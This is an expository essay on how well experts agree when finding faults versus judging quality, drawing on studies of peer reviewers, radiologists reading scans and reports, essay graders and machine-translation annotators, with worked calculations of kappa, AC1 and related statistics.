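Ordinary review comments are harder to check than arithmetic. Kim and colleagues asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews, and a second scientist independently judged 908 of them. The two scientists agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct and clearly stated, but only 60% of the time on whether it was significant, marginal or not significant.

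Most of that difference disappears after correcting for chance. Kappa was 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance. The scientists judged roughly nine in ten criticisms correct, so they would have agreed on correctness about 80% of the time by chance, compared with only about 42% for significance. The kappa for correctness implies that when one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about 36% of the time. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's statistic, which assumes less chance agreement and comes to 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance. An editor can reasonably expect a typical criticism to be correct, but a single expert can't reliably identify the incorrect ones.

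Cole and colleagues confirmed their discrepancies without trouble but could not agree on which were the most serious. After the search, they showed their readers the tables and figures with the discrepancies marked and asked whether the study's conclusion was correct. Of those who answered, 49% said no, 22% said yes, and 29% weighed the considerations without reaching a clear view.

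## Do radiologists agree more on whether something is wrong than on how serious it is?

Radiologists seem to agree more on whether a finding is present than on how suspicious it looks, provided they are told where to look. When they have to search a scan themselves, they often disagree, and seeing one another's findings resolves less of the disagreement than one might expect. They can also agree well on whether a patient needs further tests even when they choose different grades.

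A radiologist reading a scan notices a finding, describes it, grades how likely it is to be dangerous, and recommends what to do next. These steps resemble tasks from the street-lamp example, although a lump in a lung isn't a fault in a piece of work. Noticing is like fault finding, grading is a severity judgement, and choosing whether to recommend further tests is a threshold judgement. Radiology has an advantage over peer review, because a biopsy or a later diagnosis sometimes shows who was right.

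### Looking for the same nodules

Five American research hospitals set out to build a public collection of lung scans for testing software that detects nodules, small growths that are sometimes cancerous. They first had to establish where the nodules were. *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC)* (Armato, McNitt-Gray and colleagues, 2007) describes how they did this for the first 30 scans. Four senior chest radiologists read each scan alone and marked every nodule at least 3 mm across, with separate labels for smaller nodules and other abnormalities. Each then saw the other three radiologists' marks, without names, and could change their own.

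| Radiologists who called it a nodule of 3 mm or more | Reading alone | After seeing the others' marks |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 24 | 27 |
| Three | 3 | 3 |
| Two | 15 | 12 |
| One | 29 | 17 |
| **Total** | 71 | 59 |

Only 24 of the 71 nodules (34%) were marked by all four radiologists when they read independently. Unanimity among four people is a demanding standard, though, and agreement between pairs of radiologists, measured with the overlap formula for listed faults, is 0.68. That is much higher than the agreement between journal reviewers, as we'd expect, because the radiologists all knew exactly what kind of thing they were looking for.

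The second reading suggests that overlooked nodules explain only some of the disagreements. If they explained most of them, seeing one another's marks should have settled most of them. Before the swap, there were 120 occasions on which a radiologist had not called something a nodule but a colleague had. Seeing the colleague's mark changed the radiologist's answer only 15 times. On another 21 occasions, a radiologist withdrew a nodule they had marked. Agreement between pairs rose only to 0.77.

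So the four radiologists mostly disagreed about what counts as a nodule of that size. Of the 21 nodules they removed from that category, they relabelled eight as smaller nodules and nine as other abnormalities, and dropped only four altogether. Measuring size was only part of the problem. When Armato and colleagues combined the large and small nodules, the share with complete agreement fell.

Attention may matter more for minor findings. Radiologists added 350 marks across all types of abnormality after seeing their colleagues' work, most often on something they labelled as not a nodule. Armato and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the radiologists had missed these things or had seen them and thought them not worth marking. Some of the changes look like deference. In 29 cases, the only radiologist who had marked something removed the mark after seeing that nobody else had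 made it, while at least one colleague added the same mark after seeing it.

According to *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)* (2011), all four radiologists marked 928 of 2,669 nodules (35%) in the finished collection of 1,018 scans, even after seeing one another's marks. Agreement was higher in the first 30 scans, at 46%.

Radiologists' agreement on broken bones can also be modest, even though fractures might seem clearer than nodules. Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, asked seven radiologists to draw boxes around fractures in 336 X-rays of children with brittle bone disease, whose old and healing breaks make new ones hard to see. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.53 for individual fractures and 0.52 for whether an examination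 showed any fracture at all.

At least eight weeks later, the radiologists read the X-rays again with suggestions from an AI tool, and kappa rose to 0.66 for fractures and 0.74 for examinations. The tool alone was less accurate than the radiologists, but with its suggestions, the share of examinations they read correctly rose from 83% to 91%, measured against the joint opinion of two specialists.

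The count of individual fractures is less flattering. The average radiologist missed 41 of the 206 fractures in the first round and 47 in the second, while false alarms fell from 59 to 36. The radiologists agreed more partly because they stopped marking doubtful fractures, and some of those were real. (There was no comparison group that read the X-rays twice without the tool, so practice may explain part of the change.)

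### Describing a lump and grading it

Breast radiologists share a standard vocabulary called BI-RADS, which the American College of Radiology created to make their reports consistent. It has a fixed list of words for describing a lump and numbered categories for how suspicious the lump is. Categories 1 and 2 mean the radiologist found nothing suspicious. Category 3 means the lump is probably harmless, with a risk of cancer below 2%, and category 5 means the risk is above 95%. Category 4 covers the risks in between, and radiologists often divide it into 4a, 4b and 4c.

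Elverici, Zengin and colleagues (2013), in *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon*, gave two experienced radiologists ultrasound images of 245 breast lesions. A colleague had already located each lesion, so the two radiologists only described and graded them, then did so again two months later.

| Feature | Options | Kappa between the two radiologists | First radiologist against own earlier answers | Second radiologist against own earlier answers |
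|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 2 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Boundary | 2 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Effect on the image behind the lesion | 4 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Shape | 3 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Brightness pattern | 5 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Margin | 5 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| **Final category** | 5 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

Radiologists agreed less on grading than on most of the descriptions, but no less than on describing the margin. Agreement falls fairly consistently as the number of options rises. Elverici and colleagues cite an earlier study in which radiologists only had to say whether the margin was well defined, and kappa was 0.67. In the five other studies they compare, including their own, kappa for the margin was between 0.32 and 0.40. Radiologists can apparently see that an edge is irregular without agreeing on whether to call it angular or indistinct.

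Agreement was also lower on the subdivisions of category 4. Kappa was 0.47 for the category as a whole but 0.34 for 4a, 0.22 for 4b and 0.33 for 4c. A radiologist who is unsure about a 4b can err in either direction, like a journal reviewer choosing a label in the middle of the scale. The overall kappa of 0.35 may understate how closely the radiologists agreed. If the researchers used ordinary kappa, a 4a against a 4b counted as the same amount of disagreement as a 3 against a 5.

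The radiologists agreed most about category 5, with a kappa of 0.65, much as the medical journal's reviewers agreed most on outright rejection. Being at the end of the scale can't be the only reason, because category 3, at the other end, reached just 0.42. But surgeons had removed every lesion for testing, so few were obviously harmless, and the radiologists knew this, which made them more cautious. With a normal mix of patients, they might have agreed as well about the healthy ones as they did about category 5.

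Both radiologists agreed with their own earlier readings much more than with each other's. Careless reading would have lowered both kinds of agreement, so the gap probably comes mostly from stable differences in where each radiologist sets the cutoffs between ratings. Grant reviewers showed a similar pattern, in that each took off a fairly consistent amount for a weakness, but the amount differed from reviewer to reviewer.

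*Inter-reader agreement of the BI-RADS CEM lexicon* (Zarcaro, Santonocito and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a fair comparison between presence and severity, because the same three radiologists judged the same 462 lesions at every step and the study used the same form of kappa throughout. The lesions were imaged with contrast mammography, which produces an ordinary-looking breast X-ray and a second image that shows where an injected dye has collected.

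| Judgement | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Calcium deposits are the finding (ordinary image) | 0.82 |
| There is no dye uptake (dye image) | 0.79 |
| There is no lesion (ordinary image) | 0.67 |
| Type of dye uptake | 0.66 |
| Margin of a mass | 0.57 |
| Final category from the ordinary image | 0.42 |
| Final category from both images | 0.36 |

Here the radiologists agreed more on whether something was there than on how suspicious it was. This is partly because the first three rows are yes-or-no questions, while the final category had several possible answers and near misses counted as disagreement. The researchers had also told the radiologists which part of the breast to examine, so the high figures in the top rows measure something closer to checking a given spot for a fault than to an open search.

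### Two agreement scores for the same readings

In some radiology studies, how much the radiologists appear to agree depends heavily on the choice of statistic. In *Magnetic resonance imaging in diagnosis of indeterminate breast (BIRADS 3 & 4A)*, Hernández, Díaz and colleagues (2021) studied 105 women whose earlier breast examinations had been inconclusive. Four radiologists independently put each woman's MRI scan into one of the five BI-RADS categories. Kappa for the group was 0.21, which is only just "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale, but Gwet's AC1 for the same readings was 0.65, which is "substantial".

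As at the German medical journal, the gap comes from how much agreement each formula puts down to chance. Hernández and colleagues don't give the raw agreement, but with five categories the two scores imply that it was about 69%. They also imply how much chance agreement each formula assumed:

kappa = (0.686 − 0.605) / (1 − 0.605) = 0.21

AC1 = (0.686 − 0.099) / (1 − 0.099) = 0.65

Kappa's allowance for chance is so large because most answers fell in one or two categories. After discussing their differences, the radiologists placed 86 of the 105 women in categories 1 and 2. AC1 allows only 10% for chance because its formula is based on the assumption that lopsided answers involve little guessing.

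Hernández and colleagues preferred AC1 because the rarity of a condition doesn't lower it, and they describe agreement as moderate to substantial. That description is reasonable if the question is whether a different radiologist would put a woman in the same category, which would usually happen. But the kappa of 0.21 is the better guide to whether radiologists can pick out the few women who differ from the rest. For the most and least experienced radiologists, kappa was 0.08 and AC1 was 0.56. Some of the disagreement was harmless, because women in categories 1 and 2 all return to normal screening.

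### When a later diagnosis gives the answer

All four radiologists in the MRI study flagged the three women with cancer, although two radiologists gave two of the cancers a 4 when the others gave a 5. Their disagreements about whether to flag a scan therefore all concerned women without cancer, and each radiologist cleared between 78% and 89% of those women. Three cancers are too few to prove much, since the confidence interval for each radiologist's detection rate starts at 38%.

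Zarcaro and colleagues studied 160 cancers and 302 harmless lesions, confirmed by laboratory tests or at least a year of follow-up. The three radiologists judged 88%, 90% and 91% of the cancers suspicious with the dye image, up from between 74% and 78% without it. However, adding the dye image lowered their agreement on the final category from a kappa of 0.42 to 0.36. Anyone who judged the technique by agreement alone would have concluded that the dye made reading worse.

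Zarcaro and colleagues say that low agreement didn't affect diagnostic performance. That is fair for the cancers but not for the harmless lesions, of which the three radiologists correctly cleared 67%, 80% and 52%. One radiologist would have flagged roughly 60 harmless lesions as suspicious, and another roughly 145. A woman with one of those lesions could easily be told by one radiologist that it was suspicious and by another that it was probably harmless. Although the radiologists detected cancers at similar rates, each missed about one in ten, and they may have missed different ones.

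Lung screening shows more directly that people can differ on a grade and still agree on what to do. Lung-RADS, a system like BI-RADS, sorts screening scans by the risk of lung cancer, with 4A and 4B among the most suspicious categories. *Observer variability for Lung-RADS categorisation of lung cancer screening CTs* compares seven observers on 160 scans. At least two observers chose different categories for 94 of the scans. But two observers disagreed on whether the result was positive or negative for only 12 scans on average, or 8%. About half the results were positive, so two observers who guessed would have disagreed on about half the scans, and kappa for this verdict must have been around 0.85.

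(The two figures exaggerate the contrast, because one dissenter among seven is enough to put a scan among the 94. Some pairs also did much worse than average, with up to 27 scans on which they reached opposite results.)

Thirteen of the people scanned received a lung cancer diagnosis that same year. The seven observers made 91 readings of these people's scans, grading 71 as 4B and 16 as 4A. The other four readings were all of one scan, where the observers mistook a harmless nodule for the most worrying one and graded it instead. They chose the wrong nodule rather than misjudging how serious the cancer was.

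Relying on confirmed cases probably makes radiologists look somewhat more accurate than they are. Doctors mostly biopsy what someone already finds suspicious, and in the MRI study only women in categories 4 and 5 had a biopsy. If every radiologist missed a cancer, they would have agreed perfectly and been wrong, but the case might not enter the records until years later, if at all.

### Mistakes in written reports

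Radiologists' reports can also contain mistakes, such as "left" written for "right", or a conclusion that contradicts the description above it. Two studies from 2026 measured how well radiologists in China agree on such mistakes, and their results were very different.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, gave 12 radiologists 100 emergency reports, half of which contained planted errors (64 in total). Senior radiologists found 72% to 94% of the errors, mid-level radiologists 66% to 70%, and trainees 36% to 53%. Kappa between pairs of readers ranged from 0.02 to 0.66. Shen and colleagues conclude that finding errors in reports is inherently subjective, and that even experienced doctors may apply different criteria.

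Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, had two radiologists with 18 and 21 years of experience check every report in a sample of 95,582 from one hospital and 44,839 from another. Kappa for whether a report contained any error was 0.78 at the first hospital and 0.85 at the second. Positive agreement was 79% and 86%. Negative agreement was about 99% at both, but a high figure was almost inevitable at the first hospital, where more than 95% of the reports had no errors.

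Different definitions of an error are unlikely to explain much of the gap. Both teams used five types of error, and the lists overlap heavily: omissions, confusion of left and right, wrong or misspelt words, and mistakes in units or numbering. Wang and colleagues also defined their types so that no error could fit more than one, which should have raised agreement a little.

Experience seems to matter more. Wang and colleagues gave 300 of the faulty reports to three other radiologists, with 10, six and three years of experience, after teaching them the same definitions and letting them practise on five reports. They found and correctly labelled 67%, 53% and 45% of the errors, which is much closer to the result of the emergency study. They may have noticed more, since an error with the wrong label didn't count. Qwen3, an AI model that worked from the same text, scored 96%, so the text contained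 the information needed to spot the errors.

The two senior radiologists had other advantages. They worked through about 140,000 reports and settled their disagreements together, so they could have developed shared habits, a source of agreement that Krippendorff warns about. They also counted as agreeing when both found an error in a report, even if they found different errors, whereas Shen and colleagues compared readers by type of error.

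The rarity of errors can't explain the high kappas, since rarity usually lowers kappa. The positive agreement of 79% is a better measure of how often the two senior radiologists flagged the same reports. Together with the overall agreement of 97.9%, it implies that at the first hospital both flagged about 3,800 reports and only one of them flagged another 1,980. They confirmed errors in 4,431. If they upheld all the flags they shared, they confirmed only about a third of the disputed ones after discussion and agreed that the rest were not errors.

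Clear-cut errors were also not reliably easier to find. Wang and colleagues separated factual errors, such as a wrong side or unit, from interpretive ones, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from the description. The most experienced of their three test readers did better on factual errors (70% against 62%), but the other two did worse (49% against 58%, and 41% against 51%). If the shared-rules explanation were right, all three should have done better on factual errors.

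The same three radiologists agreed very well when they rated Qwen3's explanations of the errors it had flagged, on a scale from 1 to 5. Every intraclass correlation was above 0.89, both between radiologists and between each radiologist's first ratings and those they gave four months later. This is weak evidence that people agree better on ratings than on faults, because each explanation described a specific error and the radiologists were mainly checking whether that error was real. Most explanations got high marks, and the radiologists may have agreed so well because the few bad ones were plainly wrong.

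### Correcting a report and choosing between two

Few studies ask the same radiologists both to find faults in reports and to say which report is better. *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, 2023) did so with 16 radiologists and chest X-rays from the United States and India. In the first task, a radiologist saw two unlabelled reports on the same X-ray, one by an AI system and one by a human radiologist, and chose the more useful. In the second, the radiologist corrected a single report, gave a reason for each correction and said whether the error mattered clinically. Two radiologists assessed each case.

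In the main result for the first task, at least one of the two radiologists preferred the AI report in more than 60% of cases. This figure can be high even if the radiologists often disagreed, because it includes cases where only one of them preferred the AI report. Suppose it is exactly 60% and both radiologists preferred the AI report equally often. If they always agreed, each preferred it in 60% of cases. If they never preferred it in the same case, each preferred it in only 30% of cases, and they disagreed in 60%. If their choices were unrelated, each preferred it in about 37% of cases, and they disagreed in nearly half.

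When radiologists found errors in the AI system's reports, the most common reasons concerned where something was and what it was, whereas their corrections to other radiologists' reports most commonly concerned what the finding was and how severe it was. Severity was therefore among the main things radiologists disagreed about, as it was in the breast studies. But so was what the finding was, even though the first radiologist had already named it and the second only had to check.

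## Do people agree more on the errors in a text than on its quality?

People who mark the errors in a text don't clearly agree more than people who grade it. When professional translators search the same translation for errors, only about half of their marks overlap, though each accepts most of a colleague's marks after seeing them. The evidence on essays is mostly about grades, but translation researchers have collected both error marks and overall scores, sometimes from the same judges, so translation is one of the better fields for comparing the two.

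### Fifty-three readers for 300 essays

For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton asked 53 readers to grade 300 papers by American college freshmen. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives, and they had no common standard. On a scale of nine grades, 94% of the papers received at least seven different grades, and no paper received fewer than five. The median correlation between pairs of readers was 0.31.

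The grades for each paper are spread widely mostly because there were so many readers, and this makes agreement look even worse than the correlation does. Suppose each reader's grades have a standard deviation of two. If the correlation between readers is 0.31, the highest and lowest of 53 grades for a typical paper will be about seven and a half grades apart. Even at a correlation of 0.80, the gap would be about four grades, so a typical paper would still get five different grades.

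The correlation is the better guide, and it is close to the average of 0.34 for journal reviewers. Range restriction probably doesn't explain the low correlation, because the freshmen varied widely in ability. Diederich and colleagues attributed more than half of the variation in grades to random error or to the preferences of individual readers. Most of the other disagreement came from five "schools of thought", groups of readers who graded alike. We'd expect this pattern if readers gave different weights to the same qualities, as Ana and Ben did with the two street-lamp reports.

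An earlier study sounds more encouraging. In *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (1950), Torgerson and Green analysed the grades that 20 readers gave 38 essays. They reported "considerable agreement" because one large factor ran through all the readers' grades. But such a factor would appear even if agreement were modest. If the grades of every pair of 20 readers correlated at 0.31, the largest factor would account for about 34% of the variation, ten times as much as any other. The two studies may therefore have found similar levels of agreement and described them differently.

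Later researchers found that English teachers could sort papers fairly consistently on a quick general impression, but the researchers struggled to identify which qualities the teachers were responding to. People can agree on a text's quality for different reasons, as when two reviewers reject a paper for different faults.

### What a single comparison is worth

In *comparative judgement*, examiners look at two essays at a time and pick the better one. A program then fits a model like Thurstone's to many of these choices and places each essay on a scale. The reliability examiners report is for the finished scale, which combines many judges' choices about each essay, so it isn't comparable with the 0.31 for a single reader.

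A rough calculation shows how large the mistake could be. Suppose that readers' private impressions correlate at 0.31 whether they are scoring essays or comparing them, and that the pairs are random. Two readers will then pick the same essay from a pair 60% of the time. Reliability grows with the number of readings per essay as follows.

| Readings of each essay | Reliability of the average score | Reliability of the share of comparisons won |
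|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

In this example, the readers would have reached a reliability of 0.82 by scoring each essay ten times, about the same as the 0.81 they reached by comparing essays, with a quarter of the reading. An exam board that reported only the 0.81 for comparisons and the 0.31 for a single marking could wrongly conclude that comparing works far better.

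The calculation is somewhat unfair to comparative judgement. A properly fitted scale accounts for the quality of the essays each one was compared with, which raises the figures in the last column slightly. Comparing may also sharpen people's impressions, and it removes the effect of harsh marking. But to find out whether any of this helps, an exam board has to compare the two methods after the same amount of reading.

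### Labelling an error that someone has already found

Grammar seems to support the view that shared rules make errors easier to agree on. In *ArabiGEE* (Elhady, Kallas and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers independently explained the errors in 1,000 Arabic words that writers had got wrong, each paired with its correction. They chose from 374 types of explanation that they had drawn up themselves, covering word choice, spelling, word form and sentence structure. Their explanations matched exactly for 78.7% of the words.

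The annotators mostly disagreed about which of the four areas an error belonged to. For example, in a phrase meaning "their friends came", one letter has the wrong shape. The right shape depends on a vowel, which depends on the noun's grammatical case, which in turn depends on the noun being the subject. One annotator could label this only as a spelling mistake, while another could also label it as an error in word form and sentence structure. In 36% of the 213 disputed words, the annotators disagreed about whether spelling was involved at all, and in only 9% they disagreed about the broad type of spelling error.

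The annotators counted different numbers of errors in about 50 of the words, or 5% of the sample. This disagreement is low, but they knew that every word was wrong and could see the correction, so the task was much closer to checking known errors than to finding them. They had also written the scheme, so they knew it better than most annotators would.

### Turning marked errors into a score

Researchers who evaluate machine translation used to rely mainly on overall scores. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, argued that anyone who scores a translation is already reacting to its errors, so judges should write the errors down. They adapted a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which a professional translator highlights each error and gives it a type and a severity. A segment, usually a sentence or a short passage, then collects penalty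 points:

- 5 for a major error
- 1 for a minor error
- 0.1 for a minor punctuation error
- 25 for a segment too garbled for anyone to pick out separate errors.

Annotators mark at most five errors in a segment, so 25 is also the highest possible penalty.

Suppose a German sentence means "By March the town will replace 400 street lamps without raising taxes." A machine translates it as "The town will replace 400 lamps of the street until March, without raising taxes." Ana marks three errors.

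| Marked words | Type | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| until March | Mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| lamps of the street | Awkward style | Minor | 1 |
| the comma | Punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |
| **Total** | | | **6.1** |

Ben marks the same three errors as Ana but calls "until March" minor, because he thinks readers will guess what it means. His total penalty is 2.1, and Ana's is nearly three times as high. An MQM score depends heavily on how severe the evaluator judges each error to be, as well as on the number of errors.

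Freitag and colleagues compared MQM with ordinary ratings for two language pairs, English to German and Chinese to English. For each pair, six professional translators marked errors in ten versions of the same news texts, including some by human translators. Six other professionals rated the same versions from 0 to 6. Both groups put the human translations at the top, and their full rankings were almost identical. Two adjacent versions switched places in the English to German rankings, and two versions tied in one of the Chinese to English rankings.

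Crowd workers who used the same 0-to-6 scale ranked the translations differently. For Chinese to English, they put the two human translations second and seventh. So who the judges were mattered more than whether they recorded errors or gave a rating.

For individual segments, the professionals' ratings and error scores had a rank correlation of about 0.5. Ignoring ties, this means that when the ratings put one segment above another, the error scores did the same about 75% of the time. Each segment's rating and error score were already averages of three people's judgements.

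Freitag and colleagues thought MQM would be needed to separate systems of nearly equal quality. Two of the Chinese-to-English systems were only 0.04 apart on the rating scale but 0.29 apart in MQM penalty points. However, the penalty points for the ten versions covered a range about five times as wide as the ratings did, which accounts for most of the difference between the two gaps.

### How far do two people's marks overlap?

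Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, calculated how well human annotators' marks matched in two large public collections. One used MQM, and the other used Error Span Annotation (ESA), a simpler scheme in which annotators mark errors and their severity but not their type, then give an overall score. The figures use the overlap formula for listed faults, which gives 1 for identical marks.

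| | MQM, 2023 | ESA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Marks overlap by at least one character | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Same characters marked | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Marks overlap and both are major | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Marks overlap and both are minor | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Segment has no errors | 0.10 | 0.47 |

Disagreement about where an error begins and ends explains only a little of the low agreement. In the first row, annotators get full credit if their marks overlap by even one character, and they still reach only about 0.5. Most of the disagreement comes from one annotator marking something the other did not.

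Annotators agreed more on major errors than on minor ones, even though they marked minor ones more often, which should have produced more matches by chance. They agreed very poorly on which MQM segments were free of errors. Segments often ran to several paragraphs, and a single minor mark is enough to keep a long, nearly perfect translation from counting as error-free.

The MQM collection does not show that people spot broken rules more consistently than clumsy phrasing. The overlap between annotators was 0.18 for grammar and 0.14 for spelling, compared with 0.19 for awkward style. Among the common error types, it was highest for mistranslations (0.37) and omissions (0.36). Annotators had to choose the same type for an error to count as a match, so some of the disagreement may be about the label.

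Overall scores weren't reliable either. For both schemes, Krippendorff's alpha for the scores was mostly below 0.667, the usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. Almaghout and colleagues doubt that this minimum is realistic for such a difficult task. Alpha isn't on the same scale as the overlap figures, so we can't tell from them whether the annotators were more consistent in marking errors or in scoring.

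Translations into Egyptian Arabic were an exception, with an alpha above 0.90 for the overall scores. The researchers estimated that about 60% of these translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead, and annotators were instructed to give zero to anything in the wrong language or variety. (AI models with the same instruction gave these translations high scores.) People may have this sort of case in mind when they say that failures are easy to agree on, but it is unusual because the fault was obvious to all the annotators and they didn't have to decide how much it mattered.

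### Agreement falls as the work improves

Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena (2018), in *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems*, had two annotators mark errors in 100 sentences translated from English into Croatian by three systems. Kappa for whether a sentence contained any error was 0.64, and for which types of error it contained, 0.51. (The annotators sometimes discussed hard cases, which probably raised both figures.)

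Agreement (kappa) on whether a sentence contained any error was highest for the worst system, at 0.80, and fell to 0.67 for the middle one and 0.51 for the best. Klubička and colleagues think that the errors left in a good translation are less clear-cut. Chance could also have played some part, since there were only 100 sentences per system. Base rates are unlikely to explain the pattern, because kappa usually drops when one answer is very common, and most of the worst system's sentences must have had at least one error, given that the annotators marked about three per sentence.

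Agreement on quality can fall in the same way. In *Generating bilingual example sentences with large language models as lexicography assistants* (Merx, Vylomova and Kurniawan, 2024), pairs of native speakers rated AI-written example sentences for dictionaries from 1 to 5. The sentences in Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste, contained obvious mistakes, and alpha for the overall rating was 0.53. Most of the French and Indonesian sentences were good, and alpha was 0.14 for French and −0.09 for Indonesian.

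These alphas may be wrong, because the published table gives the same three values for whether the translation was correct, which looks like a copying error. But range restriction would produce this pattern. Someone who tested error marking on bad translations and ratings on good ones could easily conclude that errors are easier to judge.

### Showing translators someone else's marks

Showing translators a colleague's error marks can reveal whether they disagree about an error or merely overlooked it. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators news translations, from Chinese to English and from English to German, that already had errors marked. The translators could delete, change or add marks. Some of the existing marks were their own and others were a colleague's, but they were not told which.

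| As a share of the existing marks | Own marks | A colleague's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 81–83% | 62–67% |
| Changed | 6–8% | 12–13% |
| Deleted | 10–11% | 21–25% |
| New marks added | 30–41% | 55–59% |

Translators who got their own error marks back deleted about a tenth of them and added 30% to 41% more. Their standards had presumably stayed much the same, so the additions were probably errors they had overlooked the first time. When they received a colleague's marks, they kept or edited at least three-quarters of them. Translators therefore accept many more of the errors their colleagues mark than they find on their own.

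Translators accepted some of the marked errors out of deference. Riley and colleagues also planted false major errors by marking one or two random words that no annotator had objected to. Translators deleted 82% of these in Chinese to English and 71% in English to German, but kept 13% and 25% unchanged and edited the rest. A few translators were responsible for much of this, including one who kept 79% of the false errors.

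If translators accepted genuine marks they disagreed with at the same rate as planted marks, they actually agreed with about 70% of a colleague's marks in both language pairs. The true figure could be lower, because a planted mark on a random word is easier to reject than a colleague's plausible one.

Even 70% is much higher than the agreement between translators working from scratch, whose error marks had an overlap of 0.31 to 0.35, measured by characters. This measure gives half credit when translators marked the same characters but chose different severities. After they reviewed their own or a colleague's marks, the overlap rose to 0.36–0.39. Agreement on which of two translations was better, calculated from the translations' error scores, rose from 0.53–0.58 to 0.57–0.66. "Equally good" counted as a third answer, so people guessing evenly among the three would have agreed a third of the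 time.

Radiologists in the lung-scan study were much less willing to accept a nodule that only a colleague had marked. The task setup may explain part of the contrast, because radiologists had to add the mark themselves, while translators only had to leave an existing mark in place.

### Choosing the better of two translations

Translators can also compare two translations directly. In *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2024), six experts compared 40 pairs of Chinese-to-English translations, each with one translation by a professional and one by the AI model GPT-4. Two experts agreed on the better translation about 62% of the time on average, with a range of 50% to 82.5% across pairs of experts.

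The experts chose the human translation more often, so they would have agreed slightly more than half the time by chance, and kappa is about 0.2. We would expect roughly that from two people whose private scores correlate at 0.3, like the essay readers. Experts might agree more on other translations, since these texts came from just two documents and many of the pairs may have been close in quality.

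For the main part of the study, Yan and colleagues had pairs of experts mark errors using a version of MQM. Kappa for individual segments averaged 0.32, higher than when people chose between translations. However, the researchers had trained the annotators marking errors, checked their work on the first ten sets of translations and asked them to review their disagreements. The people choosing between translations simply said which was better. Some of the extra agreement on errors probably came from the training.

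Annotators can identify errors and compare quality in one task by marking errors in two translations shown side by side. According to Almaghout and colleagues, Song and colleagues (2025) found that this made annotators more consistent, both in the errors they marked and in which translation scored better. One likely reason is that an annotator who sees the same awkward phrase in both translations will mark both or neither.

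### Errors and scores from the same judges

In ESA, the same person marks errors and gives an overall score. *Error Span Annotation* (2024), the paper that introduced the scheme, reports that annotators agreed more and worked 32% faster than with MQM. Scores calculated from the marked errors alone worked less well than the annotators' own overall scores, so the overall scores contained information about quality that the marked errors did not. This may be because annotators can take into account errors they didn't mark and decide how much each error matters in context.

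In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated English-to-Russian translations that a 2024 conference had evaluated with ESA. New evaluators used ESA, while 13 professional translators used the researchers' own scheme, RATE, which has five levels of severity and separate scores for accuracy and fluency. Both groups assessed eight translations of each passage, one of them by a human.

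| | Original annotators (ESA) | New evaluators (ESA) | Professional translators (RATE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per segment and system | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Groups that overall scores told apart | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Groups that error points told apart | 4 | 5 | 8 |

The last two rows are close to a fair comparison because the same people scored the translations and marked errors in them. The rows show how many groups of systems differed by more than chance would explain. Error points separated the systems better for the original annotators and the professional translators, but overall scores did so for the new evaluators, so neither method was consistently better. The judges also had the errors they had marked in mind when they scored, so their scores aren't what they would have given without looking for errors.

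The number of errors marked depended much more on the evaluators than on the method. Under almost the same ESA rules, the new evaluators marked five times as many errors as the original ones. Both groups had the same instructions on what counted as an error, but they didn't search equally hard.

Popov and colleagues report that the professionals found 90% of the errors marked by the original annotators, but their calculation inflates this figure by counting a segment as a 100% match if the original annotators marked nothing in it. If 60% of segments had no marked errors, for instance, the professionals would have found only 75% of the errors in the rest. The new evaluators found 52% of the errors the professionals marked, and the professionals found 65% of those the new evaluators marked. The same way of counting may inflate these figures a little too.

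### How weak agreement can still rank systems

Translators who disagree about individual errors can still agree on which system makes more of them. Suppose system A makes an average of 1.0 errors per sentence and system B makes 1.2. Ana and Ben each have a 30% chance of noticing any given error, independently of each other. Ben will find only about 30% of the errors that Ana finds. But over 1,000 sentences, each of them will find about 300 errors by system A and 360 by system B, and each will rank the systems correctly about 99% of the time. With 100 sentences, that falls to about 77%.

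The Croatian study shows the same thing on a small scale. One annotator marked 317, 276 and 178 errors for the three systems, and the other marked 264, 199 and 132. The first annotator found about 30% more errors overall, but both annotators' counts put the systems in the same order.

The number of sentences needed depends on how difficult the comparison is. Freitag and colleagues estimated that coming close to the ranking from their full data would take about 950 segments per system for English to German and 3,700 for Chinese to English, with each segment marked once. The harshest of their Chinese-to-English annotators gave 1.8 times as many penalty points as the most lenient. Such differences in strictness do little harm if each annotator judges every system.

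Averaging works as well for overall ratings as for marked errors, which is probably why the professionals' ratings and error marks produced nearly the same ranking of the systems in 2021. So a reliable ranking from marked errors is not evidence that people agree more on errors than on quality.

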